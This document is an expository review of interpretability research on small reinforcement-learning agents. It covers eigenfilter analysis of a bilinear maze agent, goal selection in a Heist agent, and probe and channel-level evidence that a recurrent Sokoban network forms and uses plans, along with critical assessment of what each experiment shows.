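Oozeer and colleagues adapted the method to convolutions. A bilinear convolution applies two kernels to the same small patch of the grid and multiplies the results. With 3-by-3 kernels and 32 input channels, each patch contains 9 × 32 = 288 values, and each output channel has a 288-by-288 matrix that is the same at every location. Its eigenvectors have the shape of kernels, so the researchers call them eigenfilters.

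The next step was to choose an output direction. The channels in the middle of the network had no labels, so the researchers trained linear probes to detect cheese, using activations from 2,000 mazes with cheese at one square and 2,000 mazes with no cheese. The direction they decomposed therefore came from recorded activations, not from the agent's weights. During training, the probes also never had to distinguish cheese at that square from cheese elsewhere.

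A probe of this kind has one weight for every channel at every location, but an output direction for a convolution needs just one number per channel. The researchers separated the two with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites the probe's weights P, arranged as a table of channels by locations, as

P = σ₁s₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂s₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each s is a mixture of channels, each v is a map of locations, and each σ gives the size of that component. The first mixture, s₁, became the output direction for the bilinear convolution that feeds the probed layer. It accounts for only 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and reaching 90% takes 16 components. A probe that used a single location would have needed only one component, so this probe must have used different mixtures of channels in different places.

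The eigenfilters for s₁ follow from the agent's weights alone. To interpret them, the researchers ran the agent on pairs of mazes that differed only in whether the cheese was present. The top positive eigenfilter responded most strongly at the cheese but also responded to other patterns. The top negative one subtracted much of the response to those other patterns but left the response to the cheese, so together they act as a cheese detector. This explains more than the original study could about how a layer computes a cheese signal, although the label "cheese" comes from the probe and the test mazes.

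The probe scores suggest that ordinary convolutions find the cheese first and that these bilinear filters adjust the existing signal. Probes on the first convolution, before any bilinear layer, had an F1 score of 99.88%, a measure that combines missed cheese and false alarms. Probes on the outputs of the residual blocks scored between 99.88% and 100%, but those outputs include a copy of each block's input. Probes on only what the bilinear convolutions added scored between 0% and 69%.

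### How the bilinear agent performs

Oozeer and colleagues compared how well their bilinear agents and ReLU agents of the same simplified design learned the easy levels of four games: Maze, Heist, Plunder and Dodgeball. The bilinear agents generally learned faster and ended with higher rewards, though their predictions of future reward were less accurate. Both kinds of agent had fewer convolutional layers than the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied, so the comparison does not show how well a full-sized bilinear agent would perform.

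The researchers then removed eigenfilters from the maze agent and counted its steps in 20 mazes, with a limit of 200 steps per maze.

| Where filters were removed | Eigenfilters kept per channel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last bilinear convolution | 0 | Solves the mazes but takes more steps |
| Last bilinear convolution | 2 | Full performance |
| All bilinear convolutions | 0 | Fails, reaching the step limit |
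| All bilinear convolutions | 1 | Solves the mazes with some wrong moves |
| All bilinear convolutions | 2 | Full performance |

The full recovery with two eigenfilters looks like a discovery about the agent, but it follows from algebra. For any two numbers a and b,

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)².

A single output channel is the product of two weighted sums, so it can always be written exactly as a combination of two squares. The plotted spectrum accordingly has only two nonzero eigenvalues per channel, and keeping two eigenfilters leaves the layer unchanged. The agent still solved mazes with one eigenfilter per channel, which is more informative because half of the components had been removed.

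These ablations treated every channel alike, so they did not test whether the cheese filters in particular guide the mouse. The study also did not include an equivalent of the experiments on the original agent in which writing in a false cheese location redirected the mouse.

Another analysis did not need the probe, because the actions have fixed meanings. The researchers decomposed the bilinear fully connected layer near the output along the output directions for "up", "left" and the other actions. They found many nonzero eigenvalues, one of them very large and positive. When they kept only the top eigenvector for each action, the agent still solved nearly all the mazes. The output directions and eigenvectors came from the weights, and only the test of their importance required running the agent. The researchers did not establish which maze patterns these eigenvectors respond to, so the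 finding shows how compactly the layer chooses an action but not what the agent is trying to reach.

They acknowledge serious difficulty interpreting the components without data. Looking at the examples that activated an eigenvector most strongly usually didn't help either. The network still contained max pooling, which passes on the largest value in each neighborhood, so the position it selects depends on the input. The decomposition covers one layer at a time and does not extend through the pooling steps.

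### An agent with keys to collect

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* (2026), a forum post based on a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines an agent that must collect several items instead of one piece of cheese. The agent plays Heist, a maze game in which up to three keys open locks on the way to a gem. It must take the blue key first, then the green, then the red. Its network has five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the original maze agent. It had mastered the game after about 800 million training steps.

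The author first looked for channels devoted to each key, as the cheese channels were to cheese, by recording activations in a T-shaped maze. The agent occupied the same positions each time, but the object at the end of the arm changed. The same channels responded to all four objects. Their average activations rose and fell together as the agent moved, with correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in the two layers examined, but at a different level for each object.

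Activations recorded over a whole game showed a spatial pattern within the channels. They were strongly negative in the parts of the maze where the agent still had something to collect, and they jumped to nearly zero around an object's location when the agent picked it up. In one channel of the last convolutional layer, the average activation went from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 near the end.

To test whether the agent uses this pattern, the author built a cross-shaped maze with an object in each arm and no locks. When the author set the activations to zero in three arms without changing the maze, the agent went to the fourth arm every time. It still avoided the zeroed regions after the author shuffled the objects among the arms. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect, and leaving out one of the 13 reduced the success rate by up to 25%.

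This is stronger evidence than many steering experiments provide, because zero is within the normal range of these activations and close to what the agent's own network produces once an object is gone. It also helps with an ambiguity in the post, which describes the negative values both as marking places worth visiting and as suppressing future objectives. If they suppressed objectives, removing them should have drawn the agent toward those arms. The agent stayed away, so the values more likely mark places worth visiting.

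A second intervention is harder to explain. The author added one constant to every activation in a layer and watched which object the agent collected first in the cross maze:

| Layer | Constant added | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key first in 93% of trials |
| Last convolutional layer | +4.8 | Green key first in 94% |
| Last convolutional layer | −5.8 | Red key first in 52% |
| An earlier convolutional layer | +0.3 | Red key first in 75% |

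The proposed explanation is that activations become less negative as the game goes on, so raising them imitates a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. This fits the second row but does not explain why lowering the activations leads to the red key, which comes last in training. The author suggests a possible "wraparound effect" but is unsure, and cautions that the constant may not act through the mechanism the agent normally uses to select a target.

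The post also draws a conclusion about weights from interventions on activations. Setting one location in a channel to an extreme value could redirect the agent toward particular objects, and different values worked for different objects. Most of these values were above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so the author interprets the results as showing structure in the learned weights. That must be right in a broad sense, since the weights determine how the network responds to any value. But the author did not examine the kernels that receive these channels, and the experiment does not identify which kernels produce the effect.

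The author also trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Individual features still redirected the agent toward several objects, depending on the feature's level. If each channel had mixed separate signals for separate objects, the new features might have separated them. The shared coding may be particular to this agent, because most results come from one saved copy of one small network, and the details of individual channels changed over training.

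### Preferences without looking inside

Behavior can reveal more in a maze with several possible targets than it did in the single-cheese maze. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 maze agents to reach objects of particular colors and shapes, some in one stage and others in two stages with different goals. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

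For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, the researchers gave every object a score s and modeled the choice between two of them as

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the other pairs. An object's shape usually mattered more than its color, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. So these agents have fairly consistent preferences, even in situations they never encountered in training.

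Brown and Young also predicted the preferences of all 298 agents from their training histories, using ten latent variables per agent. These variables belong to a separate model fitted to the agents' choices. The agents' own networks have 4.8 million parameters each, and the study did not look for the ten variables in their weights or activations. An agent could rank objects consistently using either dedicated channels for each object, like those in the cheese agent, or shared channels, like those in Heist.

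### What the weights added

Only one goal-related claim in these later studies has direct support from weights, the account of how a layer in the bilinear agent helps detect cheese. Even there, the researchers needed activations to choose the direction and to recognize what the filters did. Evidence from weights is still missing for the original agent's supposed pursuit of several goals, its attraction to the corner, and the way the Heist agent selects its next target. The last may be the easiest to investigate, because Oozeer and colleagues had already trained a bilinear agent on Heist for their performance comparison. Decomposing its layers by their effect on the actions could show whether the same filters serve all three keys.

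## Early evidence of planning in a Sokoban network: behavior and probes

Researchers use Sokoban to test planning because mistakes that can't be undone often look like progress at the time. To solve a level, the player has to get every box onto a target. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull boxes or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and unless the corner is a target the level is lost. A box pushed into the mouth of a corridor can also cut the player off from another box at the far end.

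In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the network design whose internals later studies examined. They also published Boxoban, a collection of levels with four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight playing area. It has 900,000 basic training levels, called unfiltered. The medium levels are those a weaker trained network failed to solve in ten attempts, and the hard levels are those a stronger network failed to solve.

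### Three layers, run three times per move

The design is called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a network with a memory that it updates at every step. In a convolutional LSTM the memory consists of channels, so each square of the board has its own place in it. DRC(3,3) has three such layers with 32 channels each, and it runs all three layers three times before every move. Each run is called a tick. In each layer, the update at every square is

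new memory = f × old memory + i × candidate,

output = o × tanh(new memory).

The candidate is the new content that the layer can add to its memory. The function tanh squeezes numbers to between −1 and 1. The gates f, i and o set how much old memory the layer keeps, how much new content it adds and how much it passes on, respectively. The layer uses three-by-three kernels to compute the gates and the candidate from the encoded board, its own previous output and the output of the layer below. The bottom layer has no layer below it, so it uses the top layer's output from the previous tick.

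Because each kernel reaches only one square away, nine layer updates can carry information at most nine squares per move. The one exception is a shortcut that sends each channel's average and maximum to every square. The network also keeps its memory between moves, so it can continue a computation it began earlier. After the third tick, fully connected layers turn the result into action probabilities and an estimate of future reward.

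Training is model-free, so the designers give the network neither a simulator of the game nor a search procedure. The reward is +10 for solving the level, +1 for each box pushed onto a target and −1 for each box pushed off one, with a small penalty per step. If the trained network plans, it learned to do so from these rewards alone.

### The behavioral case

Guez and colleagues took what they call "a behaviourist approach" and deliberately did not examine the network's internals. They argued that a planner should handle new situations, learn from little data and benefit from extra computation time, and they tested the DRC on each.

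After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen unfiltered levels. An earlier agent with a built-in simulator of the game solved 84%, and two designs modeled on planning algorithms solved 57% and 56%. There are far too many possible levels for DRC(3,3) to have memorized them, but it could have learned general rules of thumb, such as keeping boxes out of corners, that also work on new levels. A large ResNet, a feedforward network with no memory, solved 96%, so most of these levels do not seem to require computation that continues from move to move.

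The network, trained on levels with four boxes, also performed well on levels with seven. Its success rate fell by only 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick. A planner should generalize this way, but so should a network that applies the same local rules around every box, as convolutional networks do.

To test data efficiency, Guez and colleagues trained networks on only 10,000 levels. The gap between success on those levels and on new ones was 6.5% for DRC(3,3) and 33.5% for DRC(1,1). DRC(3,3) also generalized better when both networks were trained to imitate an expert player. This suggests that the advantage comes at least partly from the architecture, whether or not the network plans.

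The effect of thinking time is harder to explain without planning. Guez and colleagues held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board did not change, so the network received no new information, yet the agent solved about 5% more of the medium levels. A similar network without convolutions did not improve. Still, extra time could help a network that never represents a future move, because information about a distant wall or box might need several steps to spread through the network before a rule of thumb gives the right answer.

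### A plan that probes could find

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, retrained DRC(3,3) for two billion steps and released the trained network. It has 1.29 million weights and solves 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of the medium ones.

The paper defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents its plan if a simple model can predict those actions from the network's activations, and if changing the activations changes the actions correspondingly. To count as search, the network must also generate several possible plans, evaluate their outcomes and select the best.

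The researchers trained linear probes on activations from the hard levels. One probe predicted, for every square, which way a box would next move from there, if at all. Another did the same for the agent. Two more predicted the next box the agent would push and the next target it would fill. The box-direction probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

To test whether the network uses this information, they changed its activations until the probe predicted a different direction. If h is the list of activations, p the probe's weights for the desired direction and α the score the researchers want the probe to give that direction, the new activations are

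h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖².

This is the smallest change that raises the score to α. For example, if h = (1, 0), p = (3, 4) and α = 28, the score h·p is 3 and ‖p‖² is 25. The formula adds (3, 4), which gives h′ = (4, 4) and a score of 28. The researchers also set the scores of the other directions to zero, then checked whether the agent acted accordingly.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1) | Interventions that worked, average | Best case |
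|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts fairly well, but editing the activations along its direction rarely changes what the agent does. Only the representation of box moves strongly affects the agent's behavior.

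Even there, the average intervention failed about half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent tended not to follow an edited plan that would get a box stuck, so they added the best-case score, which tries all three alternative directions and counts a success if any one works without an obvious deadlock. This reasonably allows for bad plans, but it also gives each case three chances. They suggest that interventions also failed because only the box's current square was edited, while the rest of the board still held the old plan. In a nearly empty level, the agent followed an inefficient edited route for the four steps of the intervention and then switched to a shorter one.

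### Pauses before acting

The agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and found 13,702 such loops on the medium levels, most beginning in the first five steps. They propose that training encourages the loops because they give the network time to improve its plan.

Several interventions support the view that the early loops matter mostly for the time they take, not for the movement. Holding the agent still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of motionless steps, the agent followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new networks that could choose to do nothing at a lower penalty than moving. These networks replaced many looping steps with doing nothing, while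 the combined number of looping and idle steps stayed roughly constant.

The probe results fit the same explanation. At the start of a loop, the box-direction probe had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in levels without a loop. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and 0.60 outside them. This comparison is weaker evidence than the interventions, because a plan that starts out worse has more room to improve.

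Pacing also helps explain the thinking-time result. When the network needs six extra steps to solve a level and doesn't get them, it pushes the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra time seems to prevent this push, which would make the level unsolvable.

### Larger levels

The convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but the fully connected layers that follow accept only the ten-by-ten grid used in training, which includes a border of walls. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers with probes for the next action and a small formula that combines the probes' outputs across the board. They fitted the formula on 3,000 ordinary levels and did not change the convolutional weights.

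The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than ten squares in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 levels within the original size. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of those in training. This shows that the convolutional layers do much of the computation needed to solve a level, and that what they learned applies to more than one board size. A local rule for extending a route would also work on a larger board, so the result does not show that the layers search.

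On levels where the agent has to take boxes along a zigzag path, the network solved every size up to 15 by 15 but no larger ones, no matter how many extra steps the researchers held it still. Those steps should have helped if the network only needed more time for information to travel. Something else must limit the length of the routes it can handle, but the tests do not identify what.

### Arrows on the board

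Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied their own DRC(3,3) at about the same time. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and is influenced by them when it acts.

The researchers probed for two facts about every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The answer for each is up, down, left, right or never. Some probes used the network's memory only at that square, and others used its memory across the three-by-three block around it. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same probes on the raw board. Each score below is the average of the F1 scores for the five answers, so "never",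 by far the most common, does not dominate.

| Fact about the square | Squares the probe uses | Network's three layers | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | 1 | 80–86% | 23% |
| Agent's next approach | 9 | 88–90% | 46% |
| Next box push | 1 | 87–93% | 25% |
| Next box push | 9 | 94–95% | 52% |

The baseline is easy to beat because a probe given one square of the raw board has only that square's contents, such as a wall or a box, from which to predict the future. The comparison does show that the network's representation of a square includes information from elsewhere on the board. Bush and colleagues also trained new probes at intervals during the network's training and found that most of the rise in the probes' scores came early. The information therefore depends on what the network has learned, not just on its architecture.

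The scores also indicate that the network stores its plan more like a map with directions marked on it than an ordered list of moves. Probes that use nine squares instead of one do only slightly better, so most of the information about a square is at that square. Probes that use a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead beat the baseline by only a modest margin.

Bush and colleagues then held the agent still for five steps and decoded the arrows after each of the 15 ticks. On average, the arrows predicted the agent's later actions better with each tick. In individual levels, some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until they met, and several could grow during the same tick. Sometimes an early route disappeared. In one level, the first arrows led a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way. Within a few ticks,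 a longer route around the corridor replaced them. In other levels, the arrows led two boxes to the same target before one was redirected.

The researchers also decoded the arrows in levels unlike any in training. Routes still appeared when the board had five or six boxes, and even when it had no player. When a new wall blocked a route, the network found another. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the network sometimes switched to it and sometimes kept the old one.

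### Steering the agent by its plan

To test whether the arrows matter, Bush and colleagues built 25 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 25 in which it can push one box along a short or a long path. They rotated and reflected the levels to expand each set to 200. Without intervention, the agent takes the short path.

The intervention adds the probe's weights for a chosen answer to the network's memory at a square. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and those for an arrow at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

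| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are good evidence that the network uses the arrows, because the edits changed whole routes and random vectors worked much less often. Random vectors still worked about 30% of the time in most cases, though this varied widely between vectors, so disturbing the short route is sometimes enough by itself. Success fell when the researchers left out the "never" edits, especially for the agent's own path.

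The levels were also simple and designed for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues report that they needed their more precise method to see any effect on the hard Boxoban levels. The difference in levels probably partly explains why their average of 49.3% is lower than most of the box-route success rates here, but the tasks and the definitions of success also differ.

### Plans and thinking time

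Three of Bush and colleagues' experiments link the arrows to the benefit of extra thinking time. The first used levels with one target at the entrance to a corridor and another box and target at its far end. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target is tempting but blocks the corridor. For corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps, respectively, to solve at least half the levels. Each thinking step has three ticks, so each extra tick corresponded to a little over one more square of corridor.

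This behavior is expected if a route grows backward from the far end, and the decoded arrows did grow that way. But the behavior alone would also fit any other signal that spreads along the corridor at this speed, including one that only marks the entrance as a square to keep clear.

The researchers also compared versions of the network saved every million steps during early training. Versions with better probe scores gained more from five thinking steps on medium levels. The correlation is strong, but it does not establish that the plans cause the gain, because many abilities improve together early in training.

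An intervention provides better evidence. The agent failed all 200 levels in another set of corridor puzzles unless it had extra time to think. Bush and colleagues gave it no extra time but wrote part of the correct plan into the network, either an arrow for the agent entering the corridor or one for pushing the box out of the way. With suitable settings, the agent solved levels it had failed before. The intervention can thus replace some of the time the agent would have needed to work out the plan.

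### Other architectures and Mini PacMan

Bush and colleagues also found the plan representation in a network with one layer and nine ticks and in another with nine layers and one tick, so it does not depend on having exactly three layers and three ticks. In the nine-layer network, only the later layers represented the plan clearly. Both networks solved more medium levels when given five thinking steps, with a gain of 5.3% for the nine-layer network and 0.8% for the nine-tick network. Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar but weaker plan representation in DRC(1,1), along with pacing.

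Both groups also found plans in ResNets. A ResNet has no memory, which implies that it must compute its plan afresh at every move and can't gain anything from waiting. In Bush and colleagues' ResNet, the probes for box pushes improved up to about the tenth of 24 blocks, and those for the agent's movements up to about the sixteenth. Yet interventions worked very well at the first block, where the probes were less accurate, so the block where a plan is easiest to decode may not be the one where changing it has the most effect.

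All of these networks played Sokoban, where each square of the board corresponds neatly to a place in a convolutional network. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Their evidence there comes from probing, and they call it preliminary. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

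### Does the network search?

By this point, there was strong evidence that these networks represent plans and use them. Two groups had trained separate networks and decoded future box moves from them, and changing the representations of those moves changed what the agents did. The groups disagreed about how the networks arrive at their plans, which was much less certain.

Bush and colleagues describe the process as resembling parallelized bidirectional search, because routes grow from boxes and targets at once and bad routes disappear. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their network does not search in the sense of comparing several complete or partial plans by their value. A probe could predict the network's overall estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but probably by counting the squares the agent would step on. Probes on single squares found no sign of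 separate values for competing plans. The number of thinking steps the network needed for a level was also only weakly related to the amount of work the level takes A*, a standard search algorithm.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. When a route disappears because it would block a corridor, Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has evaluated a plan. The stricter definition also requires the network to choose between that plan and an alternative according to some value. The drawings of decoded arrows don't show whether this happens, because a fixed local rule by which a wall or a conflicting route suppresses an arrow could produce the same drawings. Most of the examples also come from levels that the researchers designed to make the process easy to see.

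Neither study examined the kernels, which contain the rules by which one arrow produces or suppresses another. But Taufeeque and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders to look for interpretable features, and found that every such feature they identified was already present in a single channel, about as clearly or more so. This would make the kernels easier to read. A year later, Taufeeque and colleagues started from those channels and achieved higher intervention scores than the probes had.

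## How the Sokoban network's plan channels were identified

After the probe study, much of the same team went back to DRC(3,3) and examined its channels one at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues found that many single channels store planned moves, which they call path channels. In a path channel for boxes, a strong activation at a square means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it in the channel's direction. The researchers had also tried pruning the network, searching for circuits automatically, using sparse autoencoders and writing out the network's causal structure by hand, but they list all four methods as unsuccessful.

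Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels of memory and 32 channels of output. The probes of Taufeeque and colleagues used all 192 channel values at a square, but the later study focuses on the 96 output channels. An ablation supports this choice. When the researchers set the memory to its average at the first tick of every move, performance fell by about 21%, whereas doing the same to the outputs left the network unable to solve any level. Each tick's outputs feed into the next tick, so the network can carry most of its plan forward in them.

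### One box's path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides of a 2026 talk, illustrate the idea with the plan "go down then right". Suppose a box stands in row 2, column 3 of an open level, counting rows from the top, and its target is in row 4, column 5. The agent stands just above the box. It can push the box down twice, walk around to the box's left side and push it right twice. If the channels match their labels perfectly, they are active as follows:

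| Square (row, column) | Active box channel | Active agent channel |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | none | down |
| (2, 3) | down | down |
| (3, 3) | down | left |
| (3, 2) | none | down |
| (4, 2) | none | right |
| (4, 3) | right | right |
| (4, 4) | right | none |
| (4, 5), the target | none | none |

The box channels show the box's whole route, and the agent channels show the pushes and the two walking steps between them. No box channel is active on the target, because the box stays there. After the agent makes a move, the activation for that move disappears, so the channels show only the moves still to come. Bush and colleagues had used probes to decode the same kind of map as arrows on the board, but here each direction has its own channels.

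The map doesn't record when each move will happen. For a single box, the order follows from the route, since a box that leaves (2, 3) arrives at (3, 3). With several boxes, the map alone doesn't show which one moves first. To save walking, the agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, then another, and then returns to the first. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how the network decides when to switch.

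The table simplifies the channels. About three-quarters of them are offset from the board, nearly always by one square vertically, horizontally or both. Some, including one of the main channels for downward pushes, mark a planned move with a strongly negative value instead of a positive one. Each direction also has several channels. The researchers think the duplicates are there partly for speed, because a plan spread across channels in three layers can grow by several squares in one move.

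### Labeling the 96 channels

To label the channels, the researchers first looked at the activations of all 96 while the network played, and wrote an informal description of each one. Some descriptions are precise, while others contain question marks or the word "unclear". For a few channels, they also noted the effect of ablation. For example, ablating one channel that follows the targets changed the result in 18 of 20 levels.

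| Group | Channels | What a strong activation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A square from which the agent will push a box in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | A square from which the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined plan | 29 | Planned moves in several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The move the agent is about to make |
| Entity | 8 | Targets, and in some channels also boxes or the agent |
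| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The box-movement group has three channels for up, six for down, five for left and six for right. The next-action group has two channels per direction. One picks out the next move at the agent's square, and the other spreads that signal over the whole board, where the fully connected layers use it to choose the action. The box-movement, agent-movement and combined-plan groups make up the 59 path channels. The researchers say only that the 21 unlabeled channels have no clear meaning and are "not very useful".

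To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues fitted a linear regression to each channel. It predicts the activation at a square from 17 facts about that square:

activation = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₇x₁₇

Five of the facts describe the board at that moment: whether the square holds the agent, floor, an empty target, a box on a target or a box off a target. The other 12 describe the future, with three for each direction. They record whether the agent will push a box that way from the square, whether it will move that way from the square, and whether its next action is in that direction. Filling in these 12 required letting the network play on and recording what it did.

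The researchers also used the regression to measure how far each channel is offset from the board. They shifted the facts by up to two squares vertically and horizontally, which gives 25 combinations, and kept the shift with the smallest error. They then checked the shifts by eye. The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and actual activations, with the next-action channels included in the agent-movement group.

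| Group | All 17 facts | The five present facts only |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 66% | 21% |
| Agent movement | 51% | 13% |
| Combined plan | 48% | 23% |
| Entity | 77% | 71% |
| No label | 40% | 16% |

The present board explains little of the path channels' activity, and the agent's later moves explain much more. This is the main statistical evidence that these channels contain plans. If they only recorded where the boxes and targets are, adding facts about the future should have made little difference, as it did for the entity channels. Taufeeque and colleagues write that the present facts alone gave correlations below 20% for all channels, but their own averages are slightly above 20% for the box-movement and combined-plan groups and far above it for the entity channels, as expected for channels that mark targets.

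The fit is only moderate, since a correlation of 66% means that the 17 facts account for about 44% of the variation in an average box channel. The researchers regard the correlations as lower bounds, because yes-or-no facts cannot capture a plan that strengthens gradually or an alternative route that the network represents and then discards. The regression uses only the moves the agent made, so activation for a discarded route counts as error.

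The figures also show how much judgment went into grouping the channels. The unlabeled channels have an average correlation of 40%, not far below the 48% of the combined-plan group, and most of that correlation also comes from future moves. One unlabeled channel in the middle layer reaches 68%, above the average for box channels, while one of the next-action channels for "up" reaches only 15%. The unlabeled channels may therefore hold planning information in a form nobody has recognized yet.

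### Moves soon and moves later

A map with one arrow per square can't represent a plan that moves two boxes from the same square in different directions, for example one to the right and another down later. The network handles this with separate channels for moves in the near and more distant future.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the difference by measuring how well each channel predicts moves at different distances in time. They used the area under the curve (AUC). For a channel that marks pushes to the right, the AUC is the probability that the channel's activation is stronger at a randomly chosen square from which such a push will happen than at a randomly chosen square from which it won't. A useless channel scores 50% and a perfect one 100%.

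Short-term channels score well for moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels score well for moves further ahead, up to the end of the level. The next-action channels score 100% for the coming move, but their scores drop quickly for later moves. The researchers classify seven of the 20 box-movement channels as long-term, with at least one for each direction, but only one of the ten agent-movement channels.

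They then looked at squares where the agent pushes a box right and later pushes a box down. Before the first push, a short-term channel for "right" and a long-term channel for "down" are both active at these squares, while a short-term channel for "down" is inactive. After the push right, the short-term channel for "down" becomes active, so the later move has in effect passed from the long-term channel to the short-term one. Averaged over many squares, activation in the long-term channels for "down", "left" and "right" falls after the first move, as expected if moves are transferred this way, but the long-term channel for "up" doesn't follow this pattern.

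This division may also help explain how the earlier box-direction probe could predict moves 50 steps ahead. The probe could combine both kinds of channels, so its success did not reveal that the network stores near and distant moves separately.

### Removing what the channels had stored

The evidence so far for the path channels is correlational. Taufeeque and colleagues then tested whether the network needs what these channels accumulate over time. They replaced the values that selected channels carried over from earlier moves with values the network had computed in a single step. The network could still use the channels but lost whatever they had built up over a longer period. The researchers measured how much the solve rate dropped on medium levels.

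| Channels affected | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The random selection matters because disturbing 59 channels should do more damage than disturbing 37, whatever they contain. Disturbing path channels still caused about four times as large a loss as disturbing the same number of other channels. This is good evidence that the network relies on information that builds up in the path channels from move to move.

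The experiment is weaker evidence that the information in the path channels is a plan. The other 37 channels include the eight entity channels, which the network can largely recompute from the current picture, and the eight next-action channels, whose content changes with every move, so losing their history should not affect either group much. The researchers had already set aside the remaining 21 as not very useful. A path channel that stored something else that builds up slowly, such as a list of squares to avoid, would also have done badly in this test. The experiment also tests channels in groups, so it cannot confirm that a particular channel stands for "down" and not "left".

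### Changing the agent's next move

A second intervention tests the direction labels. If they are right, editing the channels should control where the agent or a box goes next. Taufeeque and colleagues picked a random alternative move at a step in a level, changed the activations as the labels implied, and checked whether the agent or box moved that way.

| Move the researchers tried to change | Editing channels | Editing with probes, best case | Editing with probes, average |
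|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.3% | 82.5% | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 53.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The published comparison uses the probes' more lenient best-case scores. With these scores, the channels lead only slightly for boxes. They score 86.3%, and the top of the probe's range is 85%, given its margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. For the agent, the channels score more than twice as high as the probe.

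The result for boxes is impressive because the researchers used the labels to decide which channels to change, rather than fitting an editing direction to data as they had for the probes. If a label had been wrong, the edit would have sent the box the wrong way or had no effect, so this experiment tests the meaning of the channels much more directly than the one on stored information.

The lower score for the agent-movement channels, 53.2%, fits the researchers' account, in which planning starts with the boxes. The agent-movement channels copy the box routes, shifted to the squares where the agent has to stand, and add the paths the agent must walk to reach those squares. The next-action channels then draw on both the box channels and the agent-movement channels. Editing only the agent-movement channels therefore leaves the original box plan in place, and that plan continues to favor the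 original move. Edits to the next-action channels, which come after both, were highly accurate.

The large gap between channels and probes for the agent's moves may have a similar cause. Training a probe puts weight on any channel that helps predict the agent's moves, whether or not that channel influences them. Box channels are good predictors because the agent has to be next to a box to push it. An edit along the probe's weights would then change many channels, only some of which affect where the agent goes. The published experiments don't distinguish this explanation from others.

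### Labels in four more networks

All of this work was on one trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues first argued that other copies of DRC(3,3) would probably work the same way, since copies trained by different groups perform similarly and all benefit from extra thinking time, but they acknowledged they could not prove it. They later extended the labeling to the other four networks in *learned-planner*, a public collection of five separately trained copies from FAR AI, the research organization behind the study.

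The researchers assigned the labels automatically, by comparing each channel's activations with the moves that the same network went on to make. They could not transfer labels from one copy to another because each copy starts from different random weights and nothing in training ties a function to a channel number. A channel for downward pushes in one copy may therefore do something different in another. Inspecting another 384 channels by hand would also have been slow.

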